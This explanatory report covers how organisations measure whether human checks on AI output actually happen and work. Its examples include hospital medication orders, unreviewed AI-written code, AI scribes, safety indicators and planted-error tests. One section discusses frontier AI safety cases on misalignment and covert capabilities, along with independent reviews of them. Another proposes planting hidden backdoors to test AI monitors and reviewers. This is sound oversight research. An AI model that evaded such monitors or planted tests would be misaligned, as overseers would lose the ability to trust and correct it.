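Of the 400 handoffs, 150 summaries and 30 drafts, or 45%, went forward unchecked. Only 26 of the 200 orders, or 13%, reached the ward without any check. Reporting only the 13% would understate the risk, because the pharmacist's check may not catch a mistake in the summary. Suppose that in 94 of the 124 orders that only she checked, she compared the dose with the AI's summary and never opened the record. If the summary gave the wrong weight, the dose would have looked correct. A mistake by the first agent could therefore have reached the ward unchecked in 94 + 26 = 120 orders, or 60%. A mistake that the second agent introduced could have done so in 30 orders, or 15%.

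Those last two figures are the ones to report. They also suggest that money would be better spent here on extending the software rule to every patient than on a second pharmacist who reads the same summary.

A sample of 200 is enough to be useful because missing checks are much more common than dangerous errors. The 13% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 18%, so a repeat audit would probably detect a doubling, but not a rise of two or three percentage points. The main weakness is that a handoff counts as verified however poor the check was. Review time and planted errors can help assess the quality of the checks.

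### AI-written code that nobody reviewed

Software projects provide the largest body of evidence on unverified handoffs. Public repositories preserve each pull request (a proposed code change), any comments on it, and whether the project merged it into the main version. Merging is a natural example of a consequential step.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected the histories of 2,860 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the AI-written changes that these projects merged had no human review. By February 2026 the figure was about 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for human-written changes. It seems that projects were at first willing to merge an agent's work without human review but later changed their minds.

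Unreviewed merges can fall even while individual reviewers approve more and comment less as they gain experience, which is what *Habituation at the Gate* found. The two results look like opposites, but one concerns whether anybody looked at a change and the other how carefully a regular reviewer looked. The periods also differ, since the habituation data run from January to July 2025 and most of the fall in unreviewed merges came later. A company that tracked only unreviewed merges could see steady improvement while its reviewers were paying less attention.

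Who did the reviewing also matters. The table averages across projects over the whole period, weighting each project equally, so the share with no human review is higher than the latest monthly figure.

| People who reviewed the merged change | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the person who submitted it | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
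| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

When an AI agent writes code, the developer who instructed it submits the change. If the agent counts as the author, the developer counts as an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of AI-written changes had independent human review, compared with 48% of human-written ones. If the agent counts as a tool, the developer was reviewing her own work, and the 65.5% falls to 25.4%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible. The stricter one seems better for safety purposes, because a developer who gave the agent a mistaken instruction will find it hard to notice the mistake in the resulting code.

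Some of the missing review may have been sensible. In projects that merged changes without review, 69% of AI-written changes to tests went in unreviewed, compared with 25% of bug fixes. This suggests that developers were saving their attention for riskier code, which resilience engineers would call adaptation. Whether it was good adaptation depends on how well the developers judged the risk, and the study has no data on the bugs that followed.

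In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) reported that of 33,596 AI-written pull requests in popular repositories, 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had comments only from AI agents, so 84% showed no sign of a human reviewer. These figures include changes that projects rejected or abandoned, so they don't measure how often unchecked code goes into use. The study also counted silent approvals as no review. In repositories that had pull requests from both AI and people, humans visibly took part in 30.1% of the AI-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones, so the lack of visible review was not peculiar to AI, at least in those projects.

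About 26% of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. An auditor who counted every human comment as a check would therefore overstate the amount of checking, especially for AI-written code. Duma and colleagues recommend separating these instructions from review.

### Clinical notes signed as drafted

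The nearest equivalent in hospitals is the AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note for the doctor to correct and sign. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that doctors signed 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) without changing a word. In the median note, they changed 9% of the words. These figures come from the vendor's built-in measure, which was available for only 12.7% of the pilot's 7,545 notes, so they may not represent the rest.

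Doctors varied widely in how much they edited. One changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%. Specialty explains part of the difference, since the median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in ear, nose and throat medicine. Personal style presumably explains some of the rest. It would make little sense for a hospital to set one minimum level of editing for all doctors, but it could look for a doctor whose own figure has dropped sharply.

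Whether a note was edited is also an unreliable sign of whether it was checked. A doctor may read a note carefully and find nothing wrong, or fix one comma without reading the rest. The type of edit helps a little in judging what was checked. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero across 248 notes. Evidently they were filling in what the AI had left out. It is less clear that they were looking for false statements, which can mislead whoever treats the patient next if they stay in the record.

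Doctors also adapt to the tool. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that clinicians often either edited heavily or used the AI only for the sections they considered reliable. A doctor who uses it only for those sections will have a low editing rate for a good reason. To distinguish her from a doctor who signs without reading, the hospital would have to compare a sample of signed notes with recordings of the visits. The sample can be small, but checking it takes clinical time. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* notes that little research has even compared real drafts with the final notes.

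### Rating an organisation's abilities

Hollnagel's alternative is to stop looking for one thing to count. He regards resilience as something an organisation does, so no single measurement can represent it, and he warns that people who do not understand how their organisation works often base "leading" indicators on spurious correlations. His Resilience Analysis Grid is a set of questions about four abilities. Staff rate each ability on a scale from "excellent" to "missing", according to how the organisation typically works and without scoring recent accidents. Hollnagel expects each organisation to adapt the questions, which for the medication team might look like this:

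- **Respond:** If the AI fails or the queue doubles, what will the pharmacists do, and how long can they keep it up?
- **Monitor:** Which signs of trouble does the team follow, and how does it know that they are valid?
- **Anticipate:** Has anyone planned for the supplier replacing the AI model, or for a new ward?
- **Learn:** Does the team study ordinary weeks as well as mistakes, and has anything changed as a result?

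The answers form a profile. A team might be good at responding and poor at anticipating, which no count of workarounds would reveal.

Answers to the resilience assessment grid are opinions, which is an obvious objection to relying on them. *The application of resilience assessment grid in healthcare* (Safi, Thude and colleagues, 2022) found 12 studies that had used the grid, with no agreed way to write the questions or score the answers. In some studies staff rated their own department, and in others researchers rated it from interviews. One questionnaire had 23 items on responding and three on anticipating. Several studies averaged the items into a score, which Safi and colleagues considered problematic without a statistical test that the items belong together. The grid is meant to follow an organisation over time, but only one study had repeated the assessment. Only two reported that anyone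 had made the improvements it suggested. These findings don't show that a department with a good profile has fewer accidents.

People judge "excellent" by what they are used to, so if a team's standards for review slip along with its reviewing, it may give itself the same rating every year.

Some versions of the grid have had more careful testing. Chuang, Ou and colleagues (2020), including Hollnagel, adapted it for emergency departments in *Measurement of resilience potential* and revised the questions until they considered them valid. Safi, Thude and colleagues (2022) used interviews, two rounds of expert review and a pilot to develop a version for a Danish hospital department in *The resilient potential behaviours in an Internal Medicine Department*. This kind of work can show that the questions are clear and relevant, but not that the scores predict accidents, which would require tracking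 both in many departments for years.

A better defence of the grid is that it helps people decide what to measure. All 12 studies in the review described it as very helpful for understanding how staff manage everyday work. In the only study that repeated the exercise, a Canadian emergency department discussed the four abilities at a monthly meeting, chose operational measures for them and tied those measures to an action plan. The medication team could do the same. If its pharmacists rated their ability to respond as poor because one absence halves their capacity, the hospital would have a good reason to start counting the hours when only one pharmacist is on shift.

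## Monitoring the assumptions that safety depends on

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. Managers had treated the site's low injury rate as evidence that it was safe, but the start-up was safe only if the liquid stayed below a certain level. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) points out that the unit had no sensor above the intended maximum, so the operators kept believing the level was acceptable.

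Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks organisations should monitor assumptions like that one. She defines a leading indicator as a sign that an assumption behind a system's safety has broken or become dangerously weak. Like Hollnagel, she distrusts indicators that an organisation borrows without knowing why they should work. But she thinks a careful analysis of how a particular system stays safe can produce better ones.

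### The guidance that followed Texas City

In 2003, two years before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, an official report on major incidents at the company's Grangemouth site in Scotland suggested that a focus on injury rates could give companies a false sense of safety. After the explosion, the Baker panel recommended that BP develop an integrated set of leading and lagging indicators for the risk of major accidents.

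The British guide, HSG254, explains how to build such a set. HSE tells managers to list what could go wrong, identify the controls that prevent it, and decide what each control should achieve. For each control, they then choose a lagging indicator that shows when it has failed and a leading indicator that shows whether staff are carrying out the activities the control depends on. They also set a tolerance for each leading indicator, meaning how far it may slip before someone has to follow up.

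HSE calls the pairing "dual assurance", and its main advantage is that a mismatch between the two indicators can reveal a problem. If the medication team completes every re-read on time but nurses stop more and more wrong doses at the bedside, the team is probably looking for the wrong errors. If re-reads fall behind but nurses stop no more wrong doses than before, the hospital may have been lucky so far. Audits might miss both problems because they can be too infrequent to detect a rapid change and may only confirm that a procedure exists.

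The US Chemical Safety Board investigated the explosion and called for national indicators. The American Petroleum Institute responded in 2010 with a standard, API 754, that sorts events into four tiers. The last column of the table gives a rough equivalent for the medication team.

| Tier | What a refinery counts | Medication team equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaks and other releases with the most serious consequences | An AI-drafted order seriously harms a patient |
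| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A wrong order reaches a patient and does little harm |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as a relief valve having to open | A nurse stops a wrong dose at the bedside |
| 4 | Lapses in safety routines, such as overdue inspections | Re-reads of approved orders fall behind schedule |

Companies report the first two tiers publicly under common definitions, which allows comparisons between refineries. Tiers 3 and 4 are mainly for a site's own use, and the site has more freedom to choose what it counts. Because of the zoom effect that Hopkins described, a single site has to rely on Tiers 3 and 4 and decide for itself which routines matter.

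Leveson, whose research BP partly funded, thinks decades of work on general indicators such as maintenance backlogs, minor leaks and staff surveys has made little progress. She acknowledges that most official guides tell companies to start with a hazard analysis. But she thinks these analyses mainly cover broken components and simple chains of failures, and often exclude anything that seems unlikely.

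One of Leveson's examples shows why a general indicator can mislead. After losing the space shuttle Columbia, NASA created an independent engineering authority to approve exceptions to its safety requirements. Leveson suggested watching for lengthening approval times, because engineers tired of waiting might start to bypass the authority. The medication team worries about reviews getting shorter. Both indicators are reasonable, but someone who knew only that review time was a good safety measure would not know whether to worry about an increase or a decrease.

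### Finding the assumptions

Leveson adapted her approach from assumption-based planning, which the RAND Corporation developed mainly to help the US Army plan for an uncertain future. The first step is to define the accidents that matter and the hazards that could lead to them. The medication team's main hazard is a dangerous order leaving the pharmacy.

Next, the analyst maps who controls what, and what information each controller relies on. In STPA, Leveson's hazard analysis method, the analyst then looks for four kinds of unsafe control. Someone may fail to take a necessary action, take a harmful one, act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop too soon or too late. For example, a pharmacist might release an order without reading it, approve a tenfold overdose, approve an urgent antibiotic hours late, or stop reading after the first of three drugs.

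The analyst then works out how each of these could happen. A pharmacist could approve an overdose because the AI's summary of the patient's record gives the wrong weight. The review therefore depends on the assumption that the summary is correct or that the pharmacist will open the record. A search for broken components would miss both assumptions, because the software would be running normally and the pharmacist would be doing her job.

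Leveson's main technical example is TCAS, a system on airliners that detects other aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Its designers required it to work for two aircraft approaching each other at up to 1,200 knots, because they assumed that airliners would fly at no more than 600. They also designed it for up to 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, assuming that traffic would not exceed this density for 20 years. Faster aircraft or busier skies could make TCAS unsafe without any fault in the equipment, so someone has to keep checking both assumptions.

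Other assumptions concerned people, and some of them had failed before a mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, killed 71 people in 2002. Two controllers were supposed to be on duty, but the Swiss control centre had for some time left only one in charge at night. Pilots were supposed to follow TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, if it contradicted the controller, and airlines were supposed to train them to do so, but the airline involved had long failed to provide the training. Nobody had checked whether pilots had disobeyed TCAS in earlier conflicts of this kind.

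These facts were available before the accident, which supports Leveson's case for monitoring them. But until then, the nights with a single controller had passed without a collision. An assumption can stay broken for a long time before anyone gets hurt, so finding one broken is a reason to act but does little to predict when an accident will happen.

### Plausible failures and prepared responses

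Leveson asks only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. A conventional risk assessment would instead estimate the probability that each assumption fails and concentrate on the most likely failures. Leveson distrusts such estimates, especially for new technology and human behaviour. For example, the lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 787 were assumed to cause trouble once in 10 million flight hours, but two events occurred in the first 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times the assumed rate.

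Leveson concedes that one could call plausibility a stand-in for likelihood. She argues that people have less room for error when they judge an event "possible" or "impossible" than when they assign its likelihood a precise number or a vague label such as "remote". She would still ignore some events that are technically possible, such as a meteorite hitting an aircraft.

This approach keeps awkward possibilities on the list, but it also makes the list long. Leveson would set priorities by how severe the harm could be. That works well for a plant with both minor and catastrophic hazards, but it helps the medication team less, because a wrong summary, a tired pharmacist and a new AI model could all lead to the same overdose. The team would probably still have to judge likelihood to decide what to check every day and what to check once a year.

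The organisation then decides how to protect each vulnerable assumption. Leveson distinguishes four tools:

- Shaping actions help to keep an assumption true. The hospital could set up its software so that a pharmacist cannot approve a draft without opening it.
- Hedging actions prepare for an assumption to fail. The hospital could keep another pharmacist on call for days when the queue is too long.
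- Signposts are foreseeable changes that may require new controls, with a response planned in advance. One would be the supplier replacing the AI model.
- Checks test whether assumptions still hold while the system is in use. They matter most for changes that nobody planned, such as nurses gradually coming to trust the pharmacist's signature.

Each new control creates new assumptions. The designers of TCAS worried that its instructions would distract pilots during take-off, so they let pilots switch the instructions off. This was safe only if pilots used the switch at the right times, so their use of it had to be checked too. Similarly, software that makes a pharmacist open each draft protects patients only if she also reads it.

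Leveson wants every indicator to come with the assumption it tests, a plan for how and when to check it, and an agreed response if the assumption has failed. Someone must be responsible for checking and following up. That person may need to come from outside the project, because project managers are under pressure to keep work moving. Agreeing on the response in advance makes it harder to explain away bad news. Detecting problems is not enough to prevent an accident, since an audit at Bhopal had identified most of the faults two years before the disaster.

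### Five indicators for the medication team

The table below applies the method to the AI-drafted orders. The thresholds are invented, and a real hospital would have to justify its own.

| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Action | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists have time to read every order | Review time available per order, based on next week's rota and expected orders | Under 80 seconds | Bring in the on-call pharmacist and postpone any new ward | Patient safety officer |
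| The AI is the version the hospital tested | Version number stored with each draft | Any change | Have doctors write orders themselves until the new version passes the hospital's tests | Head of clinical IT |
| The AI's summary matches the patient's record | Summaries with a wrong weight, allergy or kidney result in a weekly random sample of 100 | Two or more | Hide the summaries so that pharmacists work from the record | Patient safety officer |
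| Nurses can catch errors that pharmacists miss | Bedside checks in which the nurse compares the dose with the patient's record, out of 50 observed each month | Fewer than 45 | Have a second nurse check high-risk drugs against the record | Head of nursing |
| Pharmacists review urgent orders fast enough that wards do not bypass them | Time below which nine-tenths of urgent orders get a decision | Over 30 minutes | Give urgent orders a separate queue with its own pharmacist | Head of pharmacy |

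The team would fail the first test immediately, because its pharmacists have 72 seconds per order, which is only enough for the work itself. The 80-second threshold reserves a tenth of the time for interruptions, and the pharmacists would need about two and a quarter more hours a week to meet it. Leveson intends her method to find assumptions that were wrong from the start as well as those that became wrong later.

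The second row is a signpost, and its action had to be one the hospital could carry out. The two pharmacists have no spare time, so a plan to have a second pharmacist read every order would rest on another false assumption, even though it would sound more cautious than stopping the drafts.

The threshold in the third row is a trade-off between false alarms and missed problems. Suppose one summary in 500 normally contains such a mistake. A weekly sample of 100 would reach the threshold of two bad summaries by chance about once in 57 weeks, which is a tolerable rate of false alarms. If the error rate rose to one in 50, the sample would reach the threshold in about 60% of weeks, so the hospital would probably notice within two weeks. A threshold of one bad summary would catch the change sooner but raise a false alarm about every five or six weeks.

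The original estimate that a dangerous order reaches a patient about once in 100 weeks assumes that nurses are just as good at catching the errors that pharmacists find hardest to catch. The fourth row shows the effect of dropping that assumption. Suppose a quarter of the errors that get past the pharmacists come from a wrong weight in the AI's summary. The nurses see only a label with the resulting dose, so they cannot catch these errors. Even if they still catch 90% of the rest, a dangerous order reaches a patient about once in 31 weeks.

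Engineers have made the same mistake with equipment. Leveson notes that the blowout preventer on the Macondo well, the site of the Deepwater Horizon disaster, had redundant parts that could fail from a common cause. Such a problem would eventually show up in the nurses' overall catch rate, but monitoring what they compare the dose with should reveal it sooner.

### Safety indicators for autonomous vehicles

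UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles, connects assumptions to measurements in a similar way. The American organisation Underwriters Laboratories developed it with the safety engineer Philip Koopman. The standard centres on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The main claim depends on smaller claims, for instance that the vehicle detects pedestrians well enough at night.

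The standard requires safety performance indicators (SPIs) to test whether those claims stay true. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a measurement and a threshold, both linked to a claim in the safety case. A camera that misses 1% of pedestrians may be acceptable or dangerous, depending on what the vehicle's other sensors detect. The miss rate becomes an SPI only when the safety case specifies how good the camera has to be. How smoothly a vehicle takes corners may matter to passengers, but it is not an SPI unless a safety claim depends on it.

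When an SPI crosses its threshold, the associated claim is false and the company has to correct its argument or its vehicle. Determining whether an SPI has crossed its threshold can require data from the whole fleet. For example, if the safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres, a single incident does not show whether the actual rate is higher. Similarly, with a 95% catch rate, the medication team should expect a nurse to stop a dangerous order about once in eleven weeks, so one such event deserves investigation but does not disprove the claimed rate.

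The reverse inference is weaker. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) points out that a claim can be false while its SPI still looks fine. The indicator may miss some of the ways the claim can fail, and a large safety case has too many claims to give each one an indicator.

UL 4600 does not allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone. It also strongly recommends comparing the leading indicators' predictions with later lagging results and adjusting the leading indicators accordingly. This recommendation is valuable because it would gradually produce evidence of predictive validity, which most proposals for leading indicators lack. The medication team could similarly check whether months with more summary errors were followed by more bedside catches. With so few catches at one hospital, the team would need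 years of data or help from other hospitals.

The standard also tells companies to consider whether a software update requires new indicators. Ratiu and colleagues describe responses to a violation, from lowering the vehicles' speed or restricting where they drive to grounding the entire fleet. They also warn that a leading indicator may not give engineers enough time to respond before a loss.

UL 4600 gives companies a way to connect measurements to safety claims, but a company can satisfy the standard and still choose lenient thresholds. Underwriters Laboratories states that the standard sets neither pass/fail criteria nor acceptable levels of risk, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that the creator of a safety case decides what "safe" means in it. The most recent edition listed by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, dates from March 2023.

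### Watching for more capable AI

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Developers would link the claims in a safety case to SPIs and use partly automated tools to revise the argument when the evidence changes. The paper includes an example template for arguing that a model's hacking abilities do not pose too great a risk. A dynamic safety case is useful for frontier AI because a developer may keep changing a model, and people may find new uses for it, long after the original argument was written.

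The arguments AI developers published in 2026 have some of this structure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes numbered claims about why its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would help them do harm unnoticed. But the company replaces the report only from time to time, whereas a dynamic safety case would flag a broken claim as soon as the data showed it.

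The independent evaluator METR examined that argument in October, working only from the company's internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training.

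Capability growth therefore needs close monitoring. If a hospital's AI is safe because pharmacists check its work, a more capable AI need not reduce the safety margin. But if a model is safe mainly because it could not carry out a harmful plan, each more capable version reduces the margin, even if its safeguards and behaviour stay the same. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. A yearly check could come too late, so it would be safer to treat every substantially stronger model as a signpost and decide beforehand which safeguards it must have.

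Checking the assumption is becoming difficult, however. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, one of the models the risk report covers, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model still made mistakes, but it did too well for METR to establish an upper limit on its capabilities, just as the level sensor at Texas City could not give a reading above a certain point. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to base that judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

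People can agree on a threshold and still dispute whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's models from July had plausibly crossed it, though METR agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Both can be true because an early warning threshold should lie well short of the danger. But the warning gives people time to act only if they recognise it, so it helps to specify in advance what evidence would show that a model has crossed the threshold and who decides.

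### Assumptions nobody wrote down

The main objection to Leveson's method is that people cannot monitor an assumption they do not know they are making. The hospital may check all five rows of its table every week and still miss the assumption that matters. For instance, if nobody has thought about records from foreign hospitals, no row will cover the possibility that the AI reads a child's weight in pounds as kilograms whenever such a record arrives.

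Leveson accepts that no process will find every assumption, but thinks a structured search finds more than people would otherwise. She cites a trial at a drinking water plant, where researchers used a version of her method to identify 43 warning signs, only six of which the plant was already using. Managers and staff considered 14 of the 43 important enough to add to the plant's safety system. The trial is good evidence that the method finds warning signs that experienced staff have overlooked, but it does not show how many the method missed or whether the new ones predict accidents.

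The search also has to be practical. Leveson documented the assumptions behind TCAS while helping to certify it, and says this did not take an unreasonable effort. An early version of her method identified 250 risks in NASA's independent engineering authority, fewer than the 600 metrics a month that the shuttle programme was already collecting. Most of the 250 needed no continual monitoring, because shaping or hedging actions could deal with them. She describes her experience as anecdotal and calls for more careful evaluation.

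Some disasters also involve assumptions that people knew about. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had shown that two seals in its booster rockets could fail together, so one was not a reliable backup for the other. According to Leveson, this finding never reached the database at the NASA centre where managers made the launch decision. Better records and a named person to check them could help in such cases, but would not protect against an assumption that nobody has noticed.

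Leveson's answer for those is to learn from surprises. When a serious incident happens without any warning from the indicators, the organisation should add the missing indicator and find out why it was left out, because others may have been missed for the same reason. If a nurse caught the child's overdose, the hospital would start checking units in foreign records. It should also ask why its analysis considered only patients whose records began at the hospital, which might reveal similar problems with drug names or allergy codes.

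Ratiu and colleagues propose monitoring for such surprises directly, with what they call meta-SPIs. One detects losses that occur while all the lower-level indicators look normal, and another detects when a high-level claim fails without warning from any lower-level indicator. The medication team could count the dangerous orders that nurses stop in weeks when all five rows of the table are within their thresholds. There will be some, because even a pharmacist with enough time and a correct summary makes mistakes, but a growing number would suggest that the table is missing something.

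The hospital can learn this way because its nurses catch some of the surprises before they do harm. The approach is much less reassuring where the first surprise could be a catastrophe. Anthropic's argument about misalignment includes a separate claim that its threat modelling is sufficient, which at least gives critics a specific statement to challenge. But no measurement can confirm that a list of threats is complete, so a developer facing that risk has to look for missing assumptions before anything happens, preferably with help from outsiders who do not make the same assumptions.

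## Testing reviewers with planted errors

The medication team can measure its catch rate directly by putting known errors among the real drafts and counting how many the pharmacists catch. None of the measures so far gives this rate. Review times and handoff audits show whether a pharmacist had the chance to find an error, but not whether she found it. The hospital's records can't be used to calculate the rate either, because nobody knows how many dangerous drafts went through unnoticed.

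A hospital could instead have experts re-read its records to look for real errors. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a panel of physicians did this for 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used an AI adviser. The panel found harmful AI advice in 115 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final record, so clinicians kept out roughly 42%. Measuring real errors is a big advantage, but the panel had to read about 13 records for each harmful recommendation it found. The medication AI makes only two dangerous errors per 1,000 drafts, so experts would have to re-read about 15,000 orders to find 30 of them.

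### Threat image projection at airports

The longest-running use of planted errors is in airport security. Screeners who check X-ray images of luggage almost never see a real bomb, so they get little practice and no feedback on what they miss. Threat image projection (TIP) provides both. The software merges a stored X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, choosing its position and angle. If the screener reports the threat, the system immediately reveals that it was a test.

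Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that the projection system records every response and calculates each screener's hit rate, the share of false threats the screener finds. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. The average hit rate was 88% at the airport in the 2022 study, and about 80% and 90% in earlier studies.

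The records also show how often screeners miss each stored image. At this airport, the system showed each image an average of about 376 times in a year. That is enough for an airport to tell whether a screener scored badly because she was inattentive or because she happened to get the hardest images.

The scores mean much less if the false threats look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 test images. After correcting for deliberately including extra missed images, they found that 34% had a visible flaw or showed something implausible. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of images of bags.

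A screener who learned to look for such flaws could raise her score without getting any better at finding weapons. The 34% probably overstates how often that is possible, because the raters had just spent an hour learning to spot the flaws. When asked for a general impression, they judged only 14% of the images artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues concluded that TIP still serves its purpose, since two-thirds of the images looked realistic.

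Their study did not test whether screeners with high TIP scores are better at finding real weapons. There is some reason to doubt it, since *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners. That figure comes from a different study, so the gap between it and the TIP results does not measure how much TIP overstates screeners' performance. An organisation should still check its planted-error scores against an independent test.

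### Planting errors in AI drafts

The medication team could copy the basic arrangement. The hospital's software would copy a real draft, insert an error and send the altered copy to a pharmacist as if it were an ordinary order. It should choose the drafts at random from all shifts, so that pharmacists cannot predict the tests. Whatever the pharmacist decides, the software must stop the altered copy from leaving the pharmacy, tell her that it was a test and give her the original to review. A second, independent block at the point of release would be sensible, because a planted overdose could harm a patient if the first block failed.

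The errors should resemble mistakes the AI has made, such as those that nurses stopped at the bedside. They should also vary in severity, for example from a dose 50% too high to one ten times too high. The table lists four suggested types, which differ in what a pharmacist has to look at to notice them.

| Type of planted error | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | A tenfold overdose of a common drug | The draft itself |
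| Wrong input | A dose that fits the weight in the AI's summary, which is wrong | The patient's record |
| Omission | No instruction to monitor a drug that can damage the kidneys | Knowing what the order should contain |
| Wrong patient | A sensible order under another patient's name | The diagnosis in the record |

The hospital should report a separate catch rate for each type of error, because a good average can hide a complete failure on one type. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. People may have the same weakness. A 2026 review of research on AI-written clinical notes, *For the record*, suggests that omissions are especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice something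 that isn't there.

Detection rates should also be reported separately by severity, because missing subtle errors and missing blatant ones can have different causes. A pharmacist who misses tenfold overdoses has probably stopped reading the prescriptions, while one who misses only subtle errors may need more time or better information. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) separated its results this way for errors planted in astrophysics and machine learning papers. The strongest AI reviewers found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, while the weakest missed most of the blatant ones.

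The hospital also has to count false alarms, meaning correct drafts that a pharmacist rejects. Otherwise a pharmacist who rejected every draft would get a perfect score.

Where the software plants an error determines which controls the error tests. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies plant flaws, such as a code change containing a hidden backdoor, across everything their AI agents do. The companies would then measure the share of flaws that neither the AI monitors nor the human reviewers identify, including flaws in work that never reached a reviewer, which a test of the reviewers alone would leave out. Similarly, the hospital could put a wrong weight into the AI's summary, let the second agent draft an order from it, and see whether anyone opens the patient's record. The hospital should not extend this test to the nurses on a working ward, where a single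 failure to remove the error could kill someone.

### Trials with people checking AI output

In two recent trials, researchers planted errors in AI output and gave it to human reviewers. In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors (summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). On average the doctors missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Yet 90% of the doctors considered the drafts trustworthy.

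Doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, according to Epocrates, a medical reference service. Since they missed about two-thirds of the errors, they must often have changed the wording and left the error in.

In the other trial, reported in *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, then saw an AI's scores and said how much they agreed with each. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told participants that the AI could be wrong but did not mention the planted errors.

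The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They noticed undeserved praise (51%) more often than undeserved criticism (40%). These detection rates are low for people who had already scored the same videos. Pharmacists looking for overdoses should do better, because teaching quality is partly a matter of opinion and the experts agreed only moderately with one another.

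Dong and colleagues altered 34 scores but discarded eight of them, almost a quarter, because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error required outside knowledge. The medication team would need a pharmacist from outside the team to confirm that each planted error really is an error and that a reviewer could find it with the information available.

### How many errors to plant

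Suppose the hospital plants 30 errors and the pharmacists catch 27. The observed catch rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 74% to 97%. The team's true catch rate could still be close to its original 95%, or it could be below the 80% at which patients faced four times the original risk.

To detect a change, the hospital has to compare two uncertain figures. If the catch rate falls from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number of planted errors it needs in each period is approximately

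*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 90% to 80%, the formula comes to 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 planted errors in each period. The table gives rounded figures for other changes and shows how long each period would last if the hospital planted ten errors a week.

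| Fall in catch rate | Planted errors in each period | Weeks in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 50% | 20 | 2 |
| 95% to 80% | 75 | 8 |
| 90% to 80% | 200 | 20 |
| 90% to 85% | 700 | 70 |

A small team can therefore detect a collapse within weeks, but a slow decline could continue for a year before the team could confirm it. Planted errors would still be faster than waiting for natural ones. Once the hospital has a baseline, it would probably detect the fall from 95% to 80% after about eight weeks of planted errors, but it might need most of a year if it relied on nurses catching natural errors at the bedside.

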